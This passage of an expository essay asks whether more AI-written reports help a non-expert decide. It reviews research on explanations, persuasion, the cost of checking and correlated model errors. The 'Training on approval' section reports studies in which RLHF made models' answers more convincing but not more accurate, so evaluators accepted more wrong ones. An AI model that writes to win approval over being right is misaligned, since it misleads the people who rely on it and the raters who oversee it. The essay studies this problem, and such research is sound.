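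A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanation and how confident its wording was. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The barest version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare answers, and most confident in those with long explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated the right answer higher 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with bare answers, a difference that could easily be chance. Both figures are low partly because the experimenters assigned the confident and doubtful wording without regard to the model's actual confidence.

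A hundred extra words therefore made readers trust the answers more without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. But these answers were short, and a report of several thousand words might contain an inconsistency that a careful reader could catch. The models were also much less accurate than current ones. If today's readers are 85 per cent confident in answers that are right 90 per cent of the time, they are not overconfident. Still, better models can make readers' confidence more justified without making readers any better at spotting the remaining mistakes.

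Because the readers were poor at telling right reports from wrong ones, having more reports to choose from may lead someone to a more convincing report without making it much more likely to be right. Suppose the councillor has ten reports, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of being right, and that how convincing a report is has nothing to do with whether it is right. The most convincing of the ten will still have a 70 per cent chance of being right, but it will be far more convincing than a typical report because she picked it for that quality.

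Her chances improve if she can tell right reports from wrong ones as well as the readers in the first experiment could. Assuming that her ratings of right and wrong reports follow bell curves of equal width, the report she rates highest out of ten will be right about 80 per cent of the time. That is better than following a random report, but worse than the 90 per cent she would get by counting verdicts, under the same assumption of independence. The 80 per cent figure is probably also too high, because the readers in the experiment rated answers to different questions, some of which must have looked easier than others, while her ten reports all answer the same question.

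Steyvers and colleagues also examined what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, so that the model wrote "I am not sure" only when its own probability was low. They reanalysed the second experiment instead of running a new trial, keeping only the judgements in which the wording happened to match. In these, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they told right answers from wrong ones better than people who had read the ordinary explanations.

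But their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell people the right one, though it could still persuade the councillor to pay for the water test before she votes.

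### Explanations that raise reliance

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, measured both what people do with explanations and how confident they feel. They had 320 people predict either whether an American earned more than a certain income or whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and GPT-4o's prediction. A quarter saw only these, while the others also read an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The explanations were all roughly the same length.

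The explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy, or how closely their confidence followed their accuracy. People did go along with the AI more often when they saw explanations, although the increase was clearly significant only for the neutral wording. Extreme attempts to persuade seem to have put some people off. If so, the plain, reasonable prose usual in AI reports has more influence than salesmanship.

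People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference to some extent. But when Marusich and colleagues analysed right and wrong predictions separately, they found that explanations had increased reliance on the wrong ones at least as much as on the right ones. They had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, it would explain how people could follow a mostly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate themselves.

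Explanations did raise accuracy on Cohen and colleagues' law-school questions, but there readers could check the reasoning against the question. An explanation of why a 40-year-old with a certain job probably earns above the threshold mostly repeats the table, and readers can't use the table to show that the explanation is wrong. A report on water filters at least gives the councillor new facts, though she can seldom test them either.

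Asking another AI to choose among the reports may not remove the problem. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used two language models in place of non-expert readers to judge predictions of a household's electricity use. Well-written explanations did not make the models more accurate on any of five tasks, but extra text raised their stated confidence, apparently regardless of its content. Because the readers were language models, this is only weak evidence of how people read.

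### The number of claims

Research on political persuasion includes much larger experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), almost 77,000 people in Britain talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue. The researchers told the model to persuade them of a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with that position before and after. The model was randomly assigned one of eight approaches, including storytelling, moral appeals and a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction.

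The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. The approaches that produced more claims also persuaded more, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. Across all conditions, including different models and kinds of training, the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. Among models given their final training by their commercial developers, it accounted for 75 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average.

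Conversations with more claims often had a smaller share of accurate ones. When instructed to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 per cent were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78 per cent were accurate. Participants in the first group therefore saw nine or ten inaccurate claims in a typical conversation, compared with about two in the second group, but they also saw roughly twice as many accurate ones.

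The false claims do not seem to have been especially persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims. This makes it harder to recognise misleading text by a dishonest tone, since true and false claims appear together among the same specific statements.

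These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of quantity, because an instruction to use evidence changes what the model talks about as well as how much it says. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), limited how much the AI could write. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, AI models were more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

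For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Another version of the AI had to write messages about as short as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. Its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7.

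| Persuader | Average words per message | Average wait in seconds | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

This comparison is close to a causal test of quantity, because random assignment determined which participants talked to the restricted AI, and both versions used information to argue for the same positions. The limits cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and eliminated the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. Participants also rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it, by about 12 points on each scale. They felt less understood too, but by only about 7 points.

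Hackenburg and colleagues limited length and speed together, so nobody knows how much of the AI's lost advantage was due to length alone. Speed hardly matters for a finished report, which the councillor can read as slowly as she likes. Shorter messages may also have left out the steps that connect a fact to the conclusion, so the restricted AI's arguments could have been worse as well as fewer. A report also cannot answer the reader's doubts as they arise, as a conversation can. In the 2025 experiments, a 200-word written message moved opinion by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive. However, ten reports contain far more claims than any of these conversations.

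The first three experiments measured attitudes, which can't be marked right or wrong, so a 14-point move towards a policy could mean that someone had learned something or been misled. The fourth measured behaviour. The AI persuaded people to give almost 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, on average, than professional fundraisers did, but the size of a donation doesn't show whether the donor's judgement was accurate either. The paper's closest measure of accuracy is its check of the persuaders' claims. Across the different persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75 per cent. Participants mostly failed to notice which claims were false. People swayed by volume in this way will end up right only when the AI happens to argue for the right answer.

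When the researchers asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is somewhat reassuring for public opinion, which has time to drift back, but less so for a councillor who votes a week after reading ten reports.

### Training on approval

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade people. The councillor only asked for an analysis, so it isn't obvious that her reports will also be written to persuade her. People who expect persuasive reports anyway point to how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to a prompt and a person picks the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the developer then trains the first model to write answers that the second scores highly.

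The weakness is that the person choosing between reports can't always tell which is right. Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of reports, each with one right and one wrong conclusion. She can establish which is right in 30 pairs, and in the other 70 she picks the one that seems better. Her choices reliably reward the model for accuracy only in those 30 pairs, and in the rest they reward it for being convincing. A developer who wanted only correct reports would still be rewarding convincing ones, most of all on the questions that are hardest to check.

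Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the models in their study wrote confident explanations for answers they had low confidence in. One is that people prefer longer and more detailed explanations, so training on people's preferences would favour them. The other is that a language model writes by continuing the text so far, and once it has written an answer, the most likely continuation is an explanation that supports it. Their experiments can't separate the two causes.

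Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the first explanation directly. They had people with limited time judge the answers a model gave before and after this kind of training, both to questions about long stories and to programming problems. Training made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. Evaluators accepted wrong answers more often after training, by about 24 percentage points on the stories and 18 on the programs. The models are old, and the tight time limits probably made the effect larger, but a councillor with ten reports to read is also short of time.

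In a related test from the 2025 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind, then had it choose the best of at least twelve possible replies at each turn. With openly available models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive but slightly less accurate, with the share of accurate claims falling by 2.2 percentage points. Training for persuasion does not always reduce accuracy. Models trained to imitate conversations that had been persuasive became almost 5 points more accurate, though no more persuasive.

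The difference was larger between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released seven months apart. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers attribute the change to OpenAI's final stage of training. OpenAI has not published enough about that stage to show whether human approval was responsible, so this case is only suggestive.

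Developers can reward a model for being correct when a computer can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof or a program that has to pass tests. Much of the recent progress in AI has come in those fields. Nobody can check the choice between two water filters that way, at least until the plant has run for some years, so developers have to rely on someone's opinion of the report. An expert's opinion would be a better guide to whether the report is right than a layperson's.

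### True claims and useful length

The persuasion studies also contain the best reply to the worry they raise. Across the 2025 experiments, 81 per cent of the AI's claims were rated accurate when fact-checked, even though the models had been instructed to win an argument. A person who changes her mind after hearing twenty true claims and five false ones may well have good reasons for doing so. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that persuasion by AI could leave people better informed, depending on what it replaces. For example, someone who would otherwise have read a manufacturer's brochure has little to lose.

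An argument can mislead even if all its claims are true, so the figure of 81 per cent can't settle the matter. For example, a report on the carbon plant could contain only correct facts but omit that the resin costs half as much to run. Huang and colleagues compared reports with their source material and found that such omissions are common even when no one asks for persuasion. But the gap between 62 and 78 per cent for GPT-4o suggests that the instruction to include a lot of evidence caused much of the inaccuracy. Reports written without that instruction should do better than the worst figures in these studies.

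One persuader making 37 claims also differs from ten reports that disagree. In the experiments, all the AI's claims supported the same side, whereas six of the councillor's reports argue for carbon and three for the resin. If the reports are of similar length, carbon has about twice as many arguments, and a reader swayed by the number of arguments will side with the majority, as a believer in pooling would advise. This shortcut fails when one enormous report on the resin outweighs several short ones on carbon, or when the six reports repeat each other and she counts the same argument six times.

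Some length may help people judge even a single answer. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge whether an AI's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions were correct. Seven of the answers had a wrong conclusion attached to otherwise sound reasoning. According to the study's statistical model, people had a 54 per cent chance of recognising a wrong answer if it was of medium length, compared with 25 per cent if it was short and 31 per cent if it was long. Length made little difference when the answer was right. This may be because a very short answer gives the reader nothing to examine, while a long one makes the mistake harder to find.

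The evidence for a best length is weak. With only seven wrong answers spread over three lengths, the result could depend on one or two unusually easy questions, and the margins of error overlap. The "long" answers were also at most 150 words, which is shorter than the opening section of most AI reports. And the participants were specifically asked to decide whether each answer was correct, which they could do by comparing the conclusion with the reasoning just above it, without looking anything up. The councillor would have to consult an outside source or an engineer to find a wrong figure for resin life.

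## The view that it depends on the cost of checking

People who hold the third view think that how easily the councillor can check her reports matters more than how many she has or how well they read. To check a figure for resin life, she may have to pay an engineer for a day. If her ten reports were computer programs, she could run them and see within seconds which ones worked. When errors are easy to find, a large pile of reports gives her more chances of a good answer, since she can throw away the rest, but otherwise it mostly gives her more ways to go wrong.

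### When a check is worth making

The view rests on a short calculation. A reader should check a report if

q × d × L > c,

where q is the chance that the report is wrong, d is the chance that a check would find the error, L is the loss she avoids by finding it, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose two people have each read a report recommending a water filter for their kitchen. The report has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, the wrong filter would waste £100, and checking the report would take an hour, which each of them values at £10. One is a water chemist, who would find an error 90 per cent of the time. Her check is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × £100, or £18, so she gains £8 on average by making it. The other has no training and would find an error only 30 per cent of the time. His check is worth £6, so he is right to skip it. With these figures, checking is worthwhile only for someone who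 would find more than half of the errors.

The untrained buyer should check if a mistake would cost him more than about £167. The councillor's decision is far above that point. If the wrong plant would cost the town $1 million, even a check that finds 30 per cent of errors is worth $60,000, and an engineer who finds 90 per cent is worth $180,000. By this rule she should almost always pay for the engineer. If she doesn't, it may be because the town would bear the loss while she has to find the money and the time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a similar split in business, where firms save money by using unchecked AI output while other people bear part of the risk.

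The rule leaves out false alarms. Suppose the untrained buyer would reject 10 per cent of sound reports, each time wasting the same £100 on a worse filter. Since 80 per cent of reports are sound, false alarms would cost him £8 on average, which is more than the £6 he gains by catching errors. The check would leave him worse off even if it were free. Only experiments in which people research an answer themselves can show how common this is.

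People seem to follow something like the rule without doing the arithmetic. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), which collected users' own accounts, a quarter of participants said that whether they checked an AI's output depended on how serious a mistake would be. Another 11 per cent said they didn't check at all. The researchers thought people failed to check mostly because they didn't know the subject, which corresponds to a low d in the rule. A participant in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) stopped using language models to look for research papers because sifting through the fake ones would take "as much time or more" than finding the right information directly.

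### Reasonable but miscalibrated

The buyer can reasonably skip a check and still misjudge how likely his report is to be right. If the report has an 80 per cent chance of being right but its clear prose makes him 95 per cent confident, he is overconfident by 15 points, even though checking would have been a waste of money.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) separates two standards for judging a non-expert's reliance on AI. Reliance is appropriate by the outcome-graded standard if the advice he follows turns out to be right, and by the strategy-graded standard if following it was the best policy given what he could know. A buyer who sensibly skips the check and gets a bad filter meets the strategy-graded standard but not the outcome-graded one. Experiments usually measure overreliance by outcome, so some of what they count as overreliance may be sensible behaviour.

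His confidence also affects whether he checks, because he has to estimate q before he knows whether the report is wrong. Anyone who is 95 per cent confident in a report puts q at 0.05. Even the chemist's check would then seem worth only £4.50, and she would skip it too. So if fluent writing raises confidence more than it raises accuracy, it makes people check less than they should.

Someone who never checks may not find out that he has misjudged q. If 40 per cent of the reports were wrong, a check would be worth £12 even to the untrained buyer, but he would have to check a few to discover this. An occasional check can therefore be worth making even if it loses money on that report, because it helps him judge later ones.

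### Thirty reports and one hour

The rule applies to one report at a time, but a reader also has limited time. If she has 60 minutes and each check takes 20, she can check three reports. That is all of them if the system generates three, but only a tenth if it generates 30. If one report in five is wrong, the 27 unchecked reports will include five or six wrong ones on average.

Those wrong reports do no harm if she relies only on the three she has checked. But they can mislead her if, for instance, she read all 30 and remembers the most striking claims but not which ones she checked.

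When checks take seconds, on the other hand, extra reports can help a lot. If each attempt by an AI at a hard problem has an independent 10 per cent chance of being right, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of 30 attempts is right, and a reader with a quick and reliable test will find it. A reader who can test only three has a 27 per cent chance of finding a right answer, and further attempts by the AI don't improve her odds.

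People who favour more reports can reasonably reply that one check can settle many reports at once. If the councillor's reports disagree mainly about how much organic matter the water contains, a single laboratory test could decide between them, and she might not have known to order it after reading only one report. The time she needs for checking then depends on the number of disputed claims, which may grow much more slowly than the number of reports.

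### The maze experiments

The idea that people weigh mental effort against its rewards comes from behavioural economics. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) applied it to AI advice in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, which some researchers blamed on mental biases or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that people were choosing whether to engage with an explanation, and had little reason to do so when following it took as much effort as solving the problem.

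They ran five studies with 731 online workers. Each worker had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right about 80 per cent of the time. In a pilot, people working alone were right 83.5 per cent of the time. The easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, the medium ones 25 by 25 and the hard ones 50 by 50. Some workers saw only the exit the AI suggested. Others also saw its route, either highlighted on the maze or written out as directions such as "left, up, right, up". When the AI was wrong, its route always went through a wall, so anyone who followed the route carefully could catch the mistake.

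Vasconcelos and colleagues report their results as coefficients from a statistical model, which show the direction of an effect but can't be read as percentages. In the table, a positive number means less overreliance, and a range that includes zero means no clear difference.

| What changed | Mazes | Reduction in overreliance | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route instead of the answer alone | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
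| Highlighted route instead of the answer alone | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted route instead of the answer alone | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

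Highlighting clearly reduced overreliance only in the hard mazes, where following a coloured line takes far less effort than finding the way out. People could solve an easy maze about as quickly as they could check the route. Written directions did not help at any difficulty, because people had to trace them turn by turn. Larger bonuses made people more careful, as the rule predicts when L goes up.

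In a small follow-up, the route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, which made mistakes even easier to see. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. In another study, workers could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer, or accept less to see its route as well. They gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted route than for written directions, so they seem to have known which explanation would save them effort.

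The experiments are good evidence that the work needed to check an AI's answer affects how much people rely on it, but it is less clear that they apply to reports. A wrong route visibly hits a wall, whereas a wrong paragraph about resin life looks just like a right one, so the councillor's reports are more like the written directions than the highlighted line. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier tried a similar experiment with questions about Wikipedia passages, highlighting the AI's answer in the text. The effect did not appear to be large, and they stopped early. They think the task was too easy because people could skim even the longer passages for key words, so the theory still lacks a proper test on text. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check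 than doing the task.

Fok argues more generally that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that in most tasks the answer isn't easy to verify, whatever the explanation. The contrast between the law-school questions and the income predictions fits this argument. Reports also contain citations, which may be more useful than their reasoning. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), sources make checking easier, while explanations may only make an answer feel complete.

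### What happens when others don't check

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who face a series of tasks. For each task, they can solve it alone, accept an AI's answer or check that answer. If answers are either right or wrong, and the benefit of a right answer counts as 1, checking beats accepting in this model when q × d × s is greater than the cost of checking, where s is the person's chance of solving the task alone. The model includes s because someone who finds an error still has to find the right answer. If, after finding an error, the chemist would choose the right filter 90 per cent of the time and the untrained buyer half the time, their checks are worth £16.20 and £3 instead of £18 and £6.

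Biswas's overreliance score gives one point for accepting a wrong answer unchecked and half a point for accepting a partly right one. With a weak AI, the average score per task was 0.07 on easy tasks and 0.28 on hard ones. Across all settings, task difficulty and AI quality affected the score most, but when the AI was weak and the tasks were hard, the cost of checking had the largest effect.

Making checks easier, however, did little in one version of the simulation, where people could see others accepting answers unchecked and became more inclined to do the same. They checked only 4 per cent of the time. Cutting the effort of checking by three-quarters raised this to 12 per cent, but did not reduce what people lost through poor choices. When other people's checks were visible and highly influential, everyone checked.

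These results follow from Biswas's assumptions about how strongly people copy each other, so they are not evidence of how real people behave. But they suggest that the simple rule should also account for what other people do. If the other councillors vote after reading only the summaries, this councillor may not order the water test even if it becomes cheaper.

### Quick feedback and slow feedback

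Catalini and colleagues model the cost of a check as w × t / S, where t is how long the truth takes to come out, S is the checker's experience and w is the price of the checker's time. In their examples, t can be milliseconds for an error in a computer program and years for a venture-capital investment, so checking is cheaper in some fields than in others. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the result, but experts charge more. If one engineer has twice the experience of another and charges three times as much, her check costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues think this model explains why people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which they could check in seconds.

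Suppose a town's billing office asks an AI for ten programs to calculate water bills. A clerk who can't read code can still run all ten on last year's meter readings and compare the results with the correct bills. If nine programs fail and one succeeds, having ten has helped her. The comparison is likely to reveal errors she couldn't have found by reading the code.

Quick feedback can still be misleading. A program that reproduces last year's bills may calculate new ones incorrectly when the tariff changes. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites conflicting findings about people who check code by looking over the data it produces. In some studies this helped them catch mistakes, and in others it made them overconfident in wrong results.

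Now suppose the councillor asks for ten reports on how the town should prepare for water shortages in 2060. She can't test the plans they recommend. The town won't see the results until long after she has left office, and it will have followed only one plan, so nobody will know how the others would have turned out. She can check the arithmetic, the current population and whether the cited studies exist. These checks are worth making, but a report can pass all of them and still recommend the wrong plan, and passing them may make her too confident in its recommendation.

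*The good, the bad and the ugly*, an essay by Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises a worry about fields where claims are hard to verify. AI could greatly increase the amount of plausible but wrong information in these fields without also helping people to tell which parts are wrong.

A second essay, Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, explains why tools for checking reports might not keep up with the supply of reports. To make a checking tool very good, developers need some independent way to tell when it is right. They have this in coding and in forecasting, where they can score predictions, though the answers to very long-range forecasts come too late to use. It is much harder to get in conceptual research, where people struggle to tell a real clarification from one that merely feels satisfying. An AI can write fluent reports in all of these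 fields, so the supply can grow in all of them while checking improves only in some.

The argument applies even if AI reports are no worse than what people read before. If AI multiplied the number of good and bad reports by ten, a reader who picked one at random would be no worse off. But if the number of checks stayed the same, the share of reports that anyone had checked would fall by nine-tenths. That would hurt readers who relied on editors and reviewers, because they would have to judge more reports themselves. Forethought gives no measurements showing that this is happening, and thinks the outcome could be good or bad.

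### Whether AI can make checking cheaper

The same essay describes a hopeful alternative in which readers could trace any claim to its origin in a few clicks and see its author's track record. In a comment on Forethought's essay, a reader argues that most of the practical work of establishing what is true is checking, such as tracing evidence and gathering the best arguments on each side, and that AI makes far more of this work possible. The reader adds that getting people to want an accurate picture may be the larger part of the task. But for someone who already wants one, c falls and even mediocre checks become worthwhile. An AI check that costs 50p and finds half of all errors is worth £10 to the untrained buyer, as long as it raises few false alarms.

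False alarms are a serious problem when errors are rare. An AI checker might flag 90 per cent of invented citations but also 10 per cent of real ones. If 30 per cent of the citations were invented, about 79 per cent of its warnings would be correct, but if only 2 per cent were invented, about 16 per cent would be. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of AI tools that check citations, concludes for similar reasons that they are worth using mainly where errors are common or where a person reviews the warnings afterwards. As AI reports come to contain fewer errors, a larger share of an equally good checker's warnings will be false.

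*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that scores each answer with a quick check, accepts those with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends the rest for a thorough check. On problems in mathematics and sequential decision-making, it was about as reliable as checking every answer thoroughly, and needed far fewer thorough checks. A reader with one hour and 30 reports could use something similar to choose which three to check. But she would need to know that the scores reflect how often reports are right, and for long-range policy there are few known answers to compare them with. An AI checker may also miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the report, and Catalini and colleagues warn that its approval then creates false confidence.

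Another approach replaces one hard check with several easy ones, and it doesn't require the AI to be honest. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person questions an AI about its claim and checks the details it supplies. In a simplified case where each check misses a false claim half the time and the checks fail independently, a false claim will pass five checks only about 3 per cent of the time.

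But the checks must also let true claims through. If a true claim passes each check 98 per cent of the time, it will pass all five 90 per cent of the time. If the checks are harder and the person's mistakes lower the pass rate for each one to 80 per cent, a true claim will pass all five only 33 per cent of the time. The method therefore needs checks that a non-expert can carry out almost without error. In the paper's simulations, language models played the human's role, and the claims that passed were more accurate only for some tasks and pairs of models. Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out the checks.

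## How much a further report from the same system adds

A councillor who can't check her ten reports can still count how many agree. If six recommend the carbon plant, that looks like good evidence as long as their errors are independent. But if all ten came from one system, the six may share a mistake, in which case the sixth adds very little to the first. Researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes and whether readers take this into account.

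### When five reports agree

Suppose five reports, each right 70 per cent of the time, all recommend carbon, and the councillor had no earlier reason to prefer either filter. If the reports' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.7⁵, or 16.8 per cent, and the chance that all five are wrong is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent. Because the reports agree, these are the only two possibilities, so the probability that carbon is the better choice is 16.8 / (16.8 + 0.24), or 98.6 per cent.

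Now suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that all five repeat a single draw, perhaps because each relies on the same article, and a 40 per cent chance that they are independent. The sums become:

- All five right: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.168 = 0.487
- All five wrong: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.0024 = 0.181
- Right, given that they agree: 0.487 / (0.487 + 0.181) = 73 per cent

When reports copy one another, five that agree are hardly better than one. Copying makes a unanimous mistake about 75 times as likely as it would be among independent reports, but a unanimous right answer only about three times as likely.

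| Reports, all in agreement | Chance they are right if independent | Chance they are right if there is a 60% chance of copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 74.0% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 74.5% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 72.9% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 70.6% |

In the last column, ten agreeing reports are less convincing than three. Ten independent reports would all be right only about 3 per cent of the time, so when ten agree, by far the most likely explanation is that they are copies. Sasahara and colleagues mention related work on this "paradox of unanimity", in which overwhelming agreement becomes less reassuring once one allows for a systematic failure. Even a 10 per cent chance of copying lowers the probability that five agreeing reports are right from 98.6 to 87 per cent.

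This example assumes that a report is either copied entirely or not at all. Real reports share some sources and patterns of reasoning but not others, and how much they share has to be measured.

### Running the same system again

Reports from the same system can differ greatly. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) describes giving a commercial research agent the same prompt ten times. It measures the overlap between two reports as the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The median overlap was about 0.12 for the organisations, AI models and other entities the reports mentioned, and just over 0.01 for the web pages they cited. At those rates, two reports that each named 50 entities would share about 11, and two that each cited 50 pages would share about one. The tenth report still named entities that had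 not appeared in the first nine.

So a reader who wants facts does gain something from another report. The councillor may find the one relevant pilot study in her seventh. But the experiment covered a single system and measured variety, not correctness. Two reports can cite different pages that repeat the same press release, or reach the same wrong conclusion from different pages.

Verdicts can be far more stable than citations. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models voted five times on behalf of each voter. Claude gave the same vote all five times for more than 99 per cent of the voters, and Llama, an open model from Meta, did so for 84 to 90 per cent. For the group of voters that the models represented worst, the majority vote across five runs was wrong about as often as a single run.

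Repetition helps little, which is easier to see if we treat the system as having a separate chance of being right on each question. Each run on a question is then another draw with the same chance. Sasahara and colleagues point out that these draws are independent as long as the prompt and settings stay the same, so Condorcet's formula applies exactly. But the formula requires the system's accuracy on that question, and the councillor knows only its average accuracy over many questions.

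Taking the majority answer from several runs can help much less when some questions are harder than others. In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, a system is right 89 per cent of the time on half of the questions and 51 per cent of the time on the other half, an average of 70 per cent. The majority answer from 14 runs is right 76 per cent of the time, whereas it would be right 94 per cent of the time if every question were equally hard.

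On questions where the system is usually wrong, extra runs make the majority answer more likely to be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared single answers with the majority answer among 64 on graduate-level science questions. According to the summary in Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), voting reduced accuracy on 57 per cent of the problems for one model and 66 per cent for another. Both models were small and the questions were very hard, so these rates are probably near the high end. The councillor still cannot tell which kind of question hers is. If the system has picked up a common misconception about ion exchange, ten runs will mostly repeat it.

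Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed how well a model's agreement with itself predicts whether it is right. The data came from students on a graduate course, who had drawn 50 answers per question from versions of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. At least 40 of the full model's 50 answers agreed on 77 per cent of the same kind of science question, and the agreed answer was wrong on 48 per cent of those. A smaller version agreed with itself less often and was slightly more accurate. Current models would get far more of these questions right, so the 48 per cent is out of date, but the comparison shows that a more consistent model is not always more accurate.

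Answers with more agreement were more often right in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, though the relationship was weak. Agreement was more useful for the smaller model when the students told the model to reason step by step. In that case, by calculation from Ding's figures, its most common answer was right 72 per cent of the time when at least 40 of the 50 answers agreed, and about 38 per cent of the time otherwise. A second run can therefore be worth ordering as an easy check on a recommendation. If the same system recommends carbon on Monday and resin on Tuesday, the councillor has reason to doubt its recommendation.

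Newer models usually reason at length before they answer, and this seems to make their mistakes more alike. Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing anything else about the model. With reasoning switched on, the chance that two of the larger model's wrong answers to the same problem were identical rose from 30 to 49 per cent on a set of 500 mathematics problems, and from 61 to 74 per cent on the science questions. This chance rose in all ten comparisons across the two models, and in all nine that Althoubi could repeat using only problems that the model got wrong in both modes.

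Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, which left fewer errors for a vote to correct. On the mathematics problems, taking the majority of eight answers instead of a single answer raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point for reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. In both cases, this cut errors by about a quarter. That gain is worthwhile when each answer costs a fraction of a cent and a computer counts the votes, but it is small for the effort of reading eight reports.

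### Asking a different system

Getting the reports from different companies' models helps less than one might expect, because those models also make many of the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one leaderboard and 42 per cent on the other. If models picked wrong answers at random, the figures would be 33 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company had more errors in common, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair, from Google and the firm Writer, had no publicly known connection but gave the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time when both were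 wrong.

This also affects the use of one AI to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, the results overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the marker, because shared mistakes counted as correct. The overstatement was largest for models from the marker's own company.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the overlap as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. The formula for the number of effective votes is

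n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

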